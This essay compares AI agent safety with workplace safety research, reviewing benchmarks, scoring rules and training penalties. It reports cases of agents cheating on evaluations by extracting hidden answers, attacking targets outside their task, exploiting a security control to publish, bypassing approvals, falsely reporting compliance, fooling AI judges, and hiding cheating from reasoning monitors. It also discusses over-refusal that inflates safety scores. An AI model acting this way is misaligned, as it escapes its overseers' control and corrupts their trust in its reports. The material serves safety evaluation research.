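Banerjee and colleagues note that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it decides against it, because it does too little, or only because it lacks the necessary tool at that moment. They warn that their compliance rates do not isolate a model's intrinsic safety or establish a causal trade-off between safety and usefulness.

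Across all 16 models, agents kept to the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts at the restricted tasks, but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failed attempts, 644 broke no prohibition. Most failures on these tasks were therefore failures of task performance, and a firm that checked only for forbidden actions would miss them.

The published results also allow a rough test of whether more capable models comply better. Success on the 390 tasks without prohibitions is the best measure of capability here, because it does not depend on compliance. Its correlation with compliance across the 16 models is .42. This changes to −.48 if the two models that tied for last place overall are left out, and to −.11 if Nemotron Super is also left out. Because the correlation depends so heavily on three models, it is not good evidence that more capable models comply either better or worse.

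The same problem arises with robots. *SafeMind* (2025) describes tests in which an agent receives a harmless instruction in a dangerous setting, such as turning on a microwave that has a cat inside. An agent that refuses such tasks can have a high safety rate, so the researchers also report how often it avoids the hazard and still completes the task.

### How one score hides cheating

Some tests combine task performance and compliance in a single score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol often cheated, which made the measurement difficult. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions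 to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
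| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 20 times longer if it counts as success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lower figure puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The higher figure would put it far ahead of both.

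Counting a cheating run as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting the run as a success overstates its ability if it could not. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

Readers also cannot tell from the figures how often Sol cheated. A model that can do 11-hour tasks and never cheats could get the same score as a more capable model that often cheats. The supermarket checkout study had a related problem, because its standardised test measured what staff could do rather than what they normally did. METR's standard score combines ability and usual behaviour, since a run counts as a success only if the model finishes the task without detected cheating.

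Any cheating that METR did not detect counts as success under all three methods. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it may have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a firm's injury log may have few entries because injuries go unreported. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

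### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents had attacked targets outside the scope of their task without being asked to. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026).

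The test conditions limit what these figures can show about ordinary use. The whole environment was simulated, including the volunteer programmers whose software the agents targeted. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

The figures count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as on how often an agent tries. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts but Sol in only 18%. This would give roughly the published rates, even though neither model was more likely to break the rules. Skill makes harm more likely when an agent sets out on an attack, whereas a press operator's skill reduces the chance that an open guard leads to an injury.

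Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes a different simulation, in which Astra appeared to be safer than Sol. Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included bypassing a safeguard on live software and using a service's credentials to read private messages. However, it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Which model ranks as safer therefore depends on the setting and the kind of violation.

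An earlier case had consequences outside a simulation. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to CyberScoop, the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents trying to solve the set challenge had gone onto the internet, in what the institute called "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". The institute said the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given, IT Brief UK reports.

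This explanation fits the view that output and safety compete. Persistence helps an agent solve a hard challenge, but it can also lead it to go outside the test's limits when the permitted routes fail. However, 112 of the runs had no such incident, so trying to solve the challenge did not usually lead to harm.

### Whether more capable models comply better

The broadest comparison is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran several tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured general capability with two exams, one covering many academic subjects and the other made up of difficult science questions. The correlations below compare the models' rankings on each pair of measures.

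| Measure of capability | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both exams | Success at customer service tasks | .60 |
| Academic subjects exam | Telling safe from unsafe records of other agents' work | .71 |
| Both exams | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −.44 |

More knowledgeable models were better at their tasks and at recognising unsafe behaviour, but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. In Campbell's terms, they knew more of what safe work requires but were not more compliant. The correlation of −.44 comes from only 21 models and is barely statistically significant.

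Small samples have already misled Wang and colleagues once. With seven models, they found what looked like a trade-off between two safety tests. Models that were good at recognising harmless records as harmless tended to carry out more harmful requests, with a correlation of −.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was .02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

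The way a test measures safety can also favour weak models. In the test of harmful requests, a model's safety score depends on how much of the harmful task it fails to carry out, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest and was among the weakest on the science exam. However, the rank correlation between exam results and safety across the 18 models in the published table is only about .12, so capability does not explain the scores in general.

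In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what models choose to do from what they can do. They gave each model two tools that were supposed to achieve the same result, one acceptable and one harmful, and explicitly warned it about the harmful one. The acceptable tool then kept returning errors. The researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, and recorded which tool the model chose.

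Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. All the models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight made harmful choices more often under high pressure than under none, much as workers under pressure for output report less compliance. The researchers describe general capability as "largely decoupled" from the tendency to make these choices. They also found that models often described safety policies correctly but did not follow them, which is further evidence that knowing a rule does not ensure compliance.

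The acceptable tool always failed, so a model could comply only by leaving the task unfinished. This makes the experiment a good test of what models do when the rules and the task conflict, but it does not show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

Whether an agent keeps to the rules may also depend on the kind of rule. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* that an agent can break a policy without behaving unsafely. In their example, a shopping agent buys alcohol, buys more than one cake and exceeds a $200 budget, all against its instructions. Nobody is in danger, and an agent could exceed the budget through purchases that were each acceptable. Filters designed to detect unsafe behaviour often failed to flag records of agents that had plainly broken a policy. A model could therefore get better at avoiding danger without getting better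 at following ordinary instructions.

### How far the comparison with workers holds

Research on workers mostly explains differences between people. Wallace's study of maintenance crews, for example, compared 251 people, each with their own history and temperament. The 6,560 runs in AgentS4D come from only five models, so they are more like repeated observations of five operators than a sample of thousands. They show a good deal about how often those five work unsafely but little about why one model is safer than another. The earlier calculation about the most skilled tenth of workers does not apply here either, because it assumes a large and varied workforce.

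Models are also less independent of one another than workers are. Six of Wang and colleagues' 22 models came from OpenAI, and models from one developer probably share data and training methods. Removing one developer's models from the group of 18 could change the correlation from .02 to anywhere between −.22 and .39. If developers with more money train more capable models and also do more safety training, capability and compliance will correlate even if neither affects the other. In the three metal shops, good maintenance likewise made the better shops both faster and safer.

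An agent's behaviour also depends more on small details of its situation than a worker's usually does. In AgentS4D, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unsafe in 90% of runs with one harness and 77% with another. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when their names sounded harmful and 59.3% when the names sounded harmless, although the descriptions and warnings were the same. Renaming an unsafe practice is unlikely to change a worker's willingness to do it by that much. Traits such as conscientiousness help predict safety at work because they last, and it is unclear whether models have equally stable tendencies across settings.

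The economists' account of output and safety also needs adjusting for AI agents, because an agent, unlike a press operator, cannot be injured by its own carelessness. Any harm it does falls on other people. In this respect its compliance is like safety participation, which an incentive for output is most likely to crowd out. Restraint therefore has to come from the agent's training, its instructions or limits on what it can do.

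Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as necessary, with no memory of earlier attempts, which they cannot do with a press operator. Banerjee and colleagues ran all their tasks three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 85.5% of the time on average, and succeeded all three times on 78.2% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 85.5% on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 63% of them. Whether it succeeded therefore depended mostly on the task and partly on chance. Repeating compliance tests in the same way would show whether an agent breaks a rule reliably in a few situations or occasionally in many.

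Repetition also matters because firms can run many copies of one model. If the model breaks a rule in a certain situation, every copy in the same situation is likely to break it too. By contrast, a press operator who habitually leaves his guard open creates danger mostly at his own press, and his colleagues may have better habits.

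## How to specify and reward safe behaviour in AI agents

In the multitask model in economics, paying workers only for output draws their attention away from safety. A developer who rewards an agent only for finishing tasks risks the same result. But the developer has more ways to correct this than a factory owner, because the developer also controls the agent's training, instructions and permissions.

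### Three kinds of agent behaviour

Suppose the metal shop uses an AI agent to handle customers' refunds. The three dimensions of work behaviour apply to it as follows.

| Dimension | Press operator | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Makes good parts | Pays customers what they are owed |
| Safety compliance | Keeps the guard closed | Uses only the accounts it has permission to use, and waits for a second signature on large payments |
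| Safety participation | Reports a cracked guard on another press | Reports a suspicious account, points out that two instructions conflict, and asks before deleting records |

An agent's safety behaviour is compliance when a rule requires it in the case at hand, and participation when no rule does. For example, asking before deleting records is compliance if a procedure requires approval for every deletion, but participation if no rule covers the deletion and nobody could recover the records.

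Participation becomes unauthorised action when the agent deals with a problem itself instead of just reporting it to the right person. An operator helps by reporting the cracked guard, but may hurt somebody by rewiring a colleague's press. Similarly, the refund agent should tell the fraud team about a suspicious account, but not freeze it without permission. Even reporting can exceed the agent's authority if the agent sends customers' details outside the firm.

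*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI agent was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel, but the documentation for its task asked for a submission to a public code repository. The agent followed the documentation. A security control blocked its access to the repository, so it found a weakness in the control and used it to make the submission. The conflict between the two instructions was worth raising, but the agent resolved it on its own.

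An agent can raise a conflict only if someone receives the message. The developer therefore has to specify who the agent should contact, what it may disclose, and that it should leave the disputed item alone until it gets an answer.

Questions also take up people's time, and a developer may want to limit them. *CAPO* is a method for improving an agent's instructions. *CAPO* (2026) scores each version by the agent's success rate, with adjustments for excess tool use and for requests to people. The adjustment for requests is

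−λ(h − τ)

where *h* is the rate of requests, τ is the target rate and λ is a weight. If λ is 1 and the target is 10%, an agent that asks in 30% of tasks loses 0.20. An agent that never asks gains 0.10, even if it should have asked. CAPO changes the weight during training, which may shrink this bonus, but a version with a fixed weight would keep it. Charging only for requests above the target would avoid the problem.

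Neal and Griffin warn that rewarding compliance may weaken participation, and this applies to AI agents too. An agent that gets full marks for stopping when a rule forbids it to continue, whether or not it explains why it stopped, has no incentive to report the problem.

### Why an agent broke a rule

Campbell's three determinants of performance help a developer decide what to fix after an agent breaks a safety rule. The agent may not have had the rule when it acted, may have had the rule but been unable to follow it, or may have been able to follow it but had a stronger tendency to finish the task than to comply.

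An agent can lack knowledge of a rule even when it was given the rule at the start. A language model acts on the text it receives at each step, and when the record of a long task outgrows the available space, software cuts or summarises the older parts. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how a rule can vanish, weaken, or become attached to the wrong object. For example, a ban on deleting files until a check succeeds might become advice to clean up files when appropriate.

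Santos-Grueiro replayed records of agents' work while increasing the amount of material other than the rules. Rules in a protected part of the text remained however much was added. When the same rules were in an ordinary early message, one method of trimming the record lost them once the other material filled three quarters of the available space. In the original records, that material never filled more than about 11% of the space. The experiment is a good reason to protect rules, but it does not show how often agents lose them in practice.

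Losing a rule also doesn't always lead to a violation. In a separate test of five models, none of 90 runs produced an unsafe action, although some of the rules were missing or damaged. An agent with no reason to delete a file will leave it alone even without a ban. Still, software can take the simple precaution of checking before each action that all the relevant rules fit in the text, and stopping the agent if they don't. In 48 tests where the rules themselves took up too much space, this check prevented all 25 cases in which an agent would otherwise have continued with some rules missing.

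An agent that lacks skill may look disobedient. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that received a request with no departure airport. The agent asked the customer for the airport but also ran a search without it. It had apparently identified the missing detail and still made the error. A developer can test for lack of skill by asking the agent to take the safe route in an easy case where the shortcut offers no advantage. If the agent still fails, practice or a better tool is more likely to help than a larger penalty.

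Sometimes an agent cannot find a safe way to do its task. In 12 tasks from *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), an agent needed a message from another agent to learn how to meet a safety requirement. It completed the task safely in 88.7% of runs with the message and 14.6% without it. It violated the requirement in 10.0% of runs without the message and in none with it. The agents without the message lacked knowledge rather than skill, but penalising them would not have taught them how to meet the requirement.

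For an agent, motivation means what its training and instructions make it likely to do when it has the rule and can follow it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in 97 workplace scenarios designed so that the agent could not finish without breaking a rule. The agent could always comply by stopping early and reporting back. The researchers put the rule either in an internal document or in the user's instruction, and ran each task with and without pressure to finish, in the form of instructions to keep going and up to six automatic reminders.

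| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of cases where agents under pressure broke a document rule, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a smaller sample, 89% of the agents that broke such a rule had written it down first. One noted that an emergency payment method was only for payments that a bank had returned, then used it for a payment that lacked a signature. Neither ignorance of the rule nor the lack of a safe route can explain most of these violations. Violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so pressure does not make violations inevitable.

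Moving the rule into the user's instruction cut violations under pressure by about four fifths. This may be because developers train some models to put users' instructions ahead of text in documents, so that an attacker cannot take control of an agent by planting commands in a file. When the document contains a genuine safety rule, the same training makes an agent more likely to break it. A developer who saw only the improvement might be too quick to conclude that the agents had previously missed the rule.

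How the user responds during a task also affects whether agents follow the rules. Lee and colleagues gave agents tasks such as shrinking a store of records below a size limit, which they could do only by deleting records the firm was legally required to keep. Under pressure to finish, three open models broke the rules in 68.8% of runs when left alone. The rate was 65.3% when a scripted user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, but 41.7% when the user kept asking whether it was confident in its last action and why.

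Constant questioning demands a lot from users. Instructing agents to write down their reasons for each decision reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4% with no user present. However, one model wrote the notes in all 48 runs and still broke the rules as often as it did without the instruction, much like surface compliance in people.

### How the scoring method changes the ranking

Suppose the metal shop has to choose between two refund agents. Agent A finishes 95% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 30% of its runs. Agent B finishes 85% and breaks a rule in 5%.

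Compensatory scoring adds weighted scores, so high output can make up for violations. If each run with a violation costs 0.2 of a completed task, the scores are

A: 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.89

B: 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.84

Agent A ranks first because it finishes ten more tasks than B in every 100 runs, but it also has 25 more runs with violations. The two agents tie if a violation counts as 10/25, or 0.4, of a completed task, and B ranks first if it counts for more. The choice of agent depends on this weight, which the shop's owner may never have considered.

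Researchers also use compensatory scores in training. *CARL* (2026) adds a weighted reward for meeting constraints to the task reward when training language models to plan. *CSPO* (2026) warns that penalties often need large weights, or different weights for each problem, and can make an agent too cautious.

Conjunctive scoring gives credit only when the agent finishes the task and breaks no rule. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a test of agents that use websites, calls this Completion under Policy:

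CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ × Nₜ

Here T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent finishes task *t* and 0 otherwise, and Nₜ is 1 if it breaks no rule and 0 otherwise. If finishing and breaking a rule are independent, the scores are

A: 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67

B: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Agent B ranks first even if task completion and safety compliance are not independent. Agent A has violations in 30% of its runs, so its score is at most 0.70. Agent B leaves 15% of its tasks unfinished and has violations in 5% of its runs, so its score is at least 0.80.

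Conjunctive scoring treats trivial and grave breaches alike. If all of A's breaches consisted of forgetting to add notes to a customer's file, while all of B's consisted of deleting customers' records, B would still rank first. The method also gives an agent no incentive to avoid a grave breach after it has committed a trivial one in the same run, because its score for that run is already zero.

A mixed score can deal with both problems. If a deletion reduces a run's score to zero but a missing note lowers it by only 0.1, then A scores 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.92, B still scores about 0.81, and A ranks first. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related method in which the penalty grows with the size of the breach, so worse breaches score lower. Serious breaches still need separate treatment, since enough minor successes can outweigh almost any fixed deduction. *Grounded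 Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that a high checklist score can hide one fatal violation, so it also reports whether the agent failed any item.

### Limits and locks

A developer can set a maximum violation rate instead of a price for each violation. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which is to maximise the expected reward *J* while keeping the expected cost of violations *C* at or below a limit *d*. A common way to do this is to train on

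J − λ(C − d)

and raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit.

With a limit of 5%, agent B scores 0.85 for any λ because its violation rate is exactly at the limit. Agent A scores 0.95 − 0.25λ. If λ starts at 0.2, A scores higher, but its violations raise λ, and B scores higher once λ passes 0.4. The developer therefore does not have to guess the right value of λ in advance. But a limit on the average still allows a violation in one run in 20, which is far too many if the violation is deleting a customer's records.

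For serious breaches, making the action impossible is safer than penalising it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a penalty with an override in simulated control tasks, such as flying a small drone. The override replaced any action that a check predicted would be unsafe, so by design there were no violations. With the penalty alone, the best version of the drone's controller had a violation rate of 35%, and the final version had a rate of 59%. The controllers were not language agents, but a firm can apply the same idea by giving the refund agent no permission to delete records.

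Technical restrictions are less useful if the agent can bypass them itself. Many of the tools in Unfinished-Bench had an emergency option that bypassed the normal approval. Lee and colleagues examined 178 violations closely, and the most common kind, with 52 cases, was using such an option after the normal route was blocked. A firm that needs an emergency option could require a person to activate it. Other rules, such as a ban on misleading customers, are hard to enforce through technical restrictions, so scores and penalties still matter.

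### Tests that expose inaction

An agent that does nothing breaks few rules, as some of the earlier benchmark results suggested. Zhu designed paired tests to detect such agents. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has already done a required check. The agent commits to one course of action, and the software runs it in both versions.

| Agent's choice | Check already done | Check not yet done |
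|---|---|---|
| Do the check, then act | Finishes | Finishes safely |
| Act at once | Finishes | Breaks the rule |
| Do nothing | Does not finish | Does not finish, but breaks no rule |

A reckless agent would have a perfect completion rate in the middle column, and an inactive one would have no violations in the last column, but only an agent that does the check succeeds in both.

In one experiment, the last agent in a team of four acted with or without a message from the other agents. Without the message, it finished 56% of the safe versions of the task and broke the rule in 1.0% of the risky ones. With the message, those rates rose to 96.5% and 21.4%. A test that counted only violations would have favoured withholding the message. A single agent working alone finished 93.2% of the safe versions and broke the rule in 0.7% of the risky ones. The single-agent setup differed from the team's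 in several ways, so this result does not show that single agents are safer, but it does show that an agent can rarely break the rule and still finish most of its work.

Zhu also tried two safety instructions. Telling the agent to treat its colleagues' recommendations as evidence rather than orders reduced violations by 9.4 percentage points, but reduced completion of the safe versions by 17.7 points. Telling it to check the requirements before acting reduced both by 8.9 points.

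Whether such an instruction is worthwhile depends on how often the risky version occurs in real work. If it occurs in one task in 100, then over 10,000 tasks the instruction to check would prevent about nine violations and leave about 880 safe tasks unfinished, nearly 100 for each violation prevented. That might be worthwhile if the violation empties a customer's bank account, but not if it leaves a note out of a file. The percentages may not apply to a real firm, because the tasks were artificial and Zhu had no independent people judge how realistic they were.

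### What models learn from imperfect scores

All these scores depend on being able to tell when an agent has broken a rule. Developers often use another AI model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive to check every run. Training against an unreliable judge can teach the agent to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues trained a small model, the auditor, to pose as a customer and try to make a flight-booking agent break its rules. They rewarded the auditor when it succeeded. Code checked 16 of the 20 rules, and an AI judge helped to check the other four. When two of the researchers labelled 208 of the judge's cases by hand, they agreed almost perfectly, but the judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases.

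With one training method, the auditor model learned to exploit this weakness. The judge reported more and more violations of the rule that the booking agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. The number rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a later check by code confirmed none of them. There was no such rise with another training method, so the problem is not inevitable. A working agent rewarded by a similar judge could learn to look compliant in the same way.

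The experiment also found that a fixed list of test conversations exposed violations of only one of the 20 rules, while the best trained auditors exposed 11, even after the code had replaced the AI judge. Even these auditors learned little about the rules for making and cancelling bookings, because over 90% of the agent's actions were searches. When an agent is cautious, testers may not notice that its most important safeguards are untested.

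*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model works on a task without changing its training. The method is meant for agents that become less safe as they try to improve their results, such as an agent that makes its social media posts more popular by making them more toxic. Before starting, the model writes three to five specific safety constraints. It then generates several possible actions, combines and alters them, and picks one that balances safety and usefulness. If every option breaks a constraint, the model stops.

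In simulated tasks with tools, the method reduced unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0% with GPT-4, while helpfulness ratings fell slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28. A second table in the paper gives 0.7% for the same method and model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Another AI model judged which runs were unsafe, and all the models tested are now old. The method also needs several times as many calls to the model. Even so, the results suggest that agents can often work out a relevant rule that the user forgot to mention.

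Penalties can also teach concealment, much as workers can earn a bonus for low injury counts by hiding injuries. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises work in which training lowered the score it penalised, but the behaviour continued. The results ranged from honest to concealed behaviour, depending on the training settings. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models wrote out their reasoning and a monitor checked it for signs of cheating. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor slowed the rise in cheating, but the models still learned to cheat, and their reasoning became a less reliable indicator of cheating. Some of this happened even without the extra reward.

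Other penalties have worked better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added new penalties as bad habits appeared in a model's replies. Many became much rarer, although the most common ones persisted at low rates. The study looked at behaviour in the replies, which is harder to disguise than the reasoning behind it.

An agent's own account of its work is an especially poor basis for rewards. Lee and colleagues examined 178 violations in Unfinished-Bench, and in 60 of them the agent falsely reported at the end that it had complied. One agent invented a note saying the finance director had approved an official return, submitted the return, and then reported the approval as fact. The researchers counted violations from the tools' records and the final state of the system, so false reports did not affect their results.

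A developer can still make honesty the better choice for an agent. Suppose a shortcut raises an agent's expected score by 0.2, and audits find one in four of the violations that agents hide. The penalty for an admitted violation has to be more than 0.2, or the agent still gains by taking the shortcut. The penalty for a hidden violation has to be more than four times as large, and therefore more than 0.8, or the agent loses less on average by hiding it than by admitting it. If audits found half of the hidden violations, a penalty just above 0.4 would be enough, so better audits allow milder penalties.

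### Whether a complete specification would be enough

If an agent's instructions included every relevant rule, breaking one would mean failing to finish the task as specified. Compliance would then be part of task performance, and the completion rate would be the only score a developer needed. This argument applies the view that safe work is simply good work to the writing of instructions.

The argument has some merit. Stating the rule in the user's instruction greatly reduced violations in Unfinished-Bench, so developers and users should do it when they can. Banerjee and colleagues score success this way, but they also report compliance separately, which distinguishes agents that break rules from those that leave work unfinished.

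A complete specification is also rarely possible. Wan and colleagues argue that users cannot list every safety requirement when they set a task. Each organisation in Unfinished-Bench had between 58 and 70 internal documents, and some rules applied only because of facts the user might not know, such as a missing signature or a job that another team was running. A user who copied out every rule would include some that did not suit the task, and the agent would have to decide which to follow.

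Even with a complete specification, the completion rate would be a poor measure of rare harms. Suppose that every instruction clearly bans deleting customers' records, but the ban matters in only one run in 10,000, and an agent ignores it every time it matters. A developer who tests the agent on 1,000 ordinary runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no violation, but a firm that uses it a million times a year can expect about 100. The agent's completion rate would be only 0.01 percentage points lower than that of an agent that always obeyed the ban, so training on ordinary runs would give it almost no incentive to learn the rule. To test or teach the rule, the developer has to create the rare situation, along with a safe version in which deleting the records is the right thing to do.
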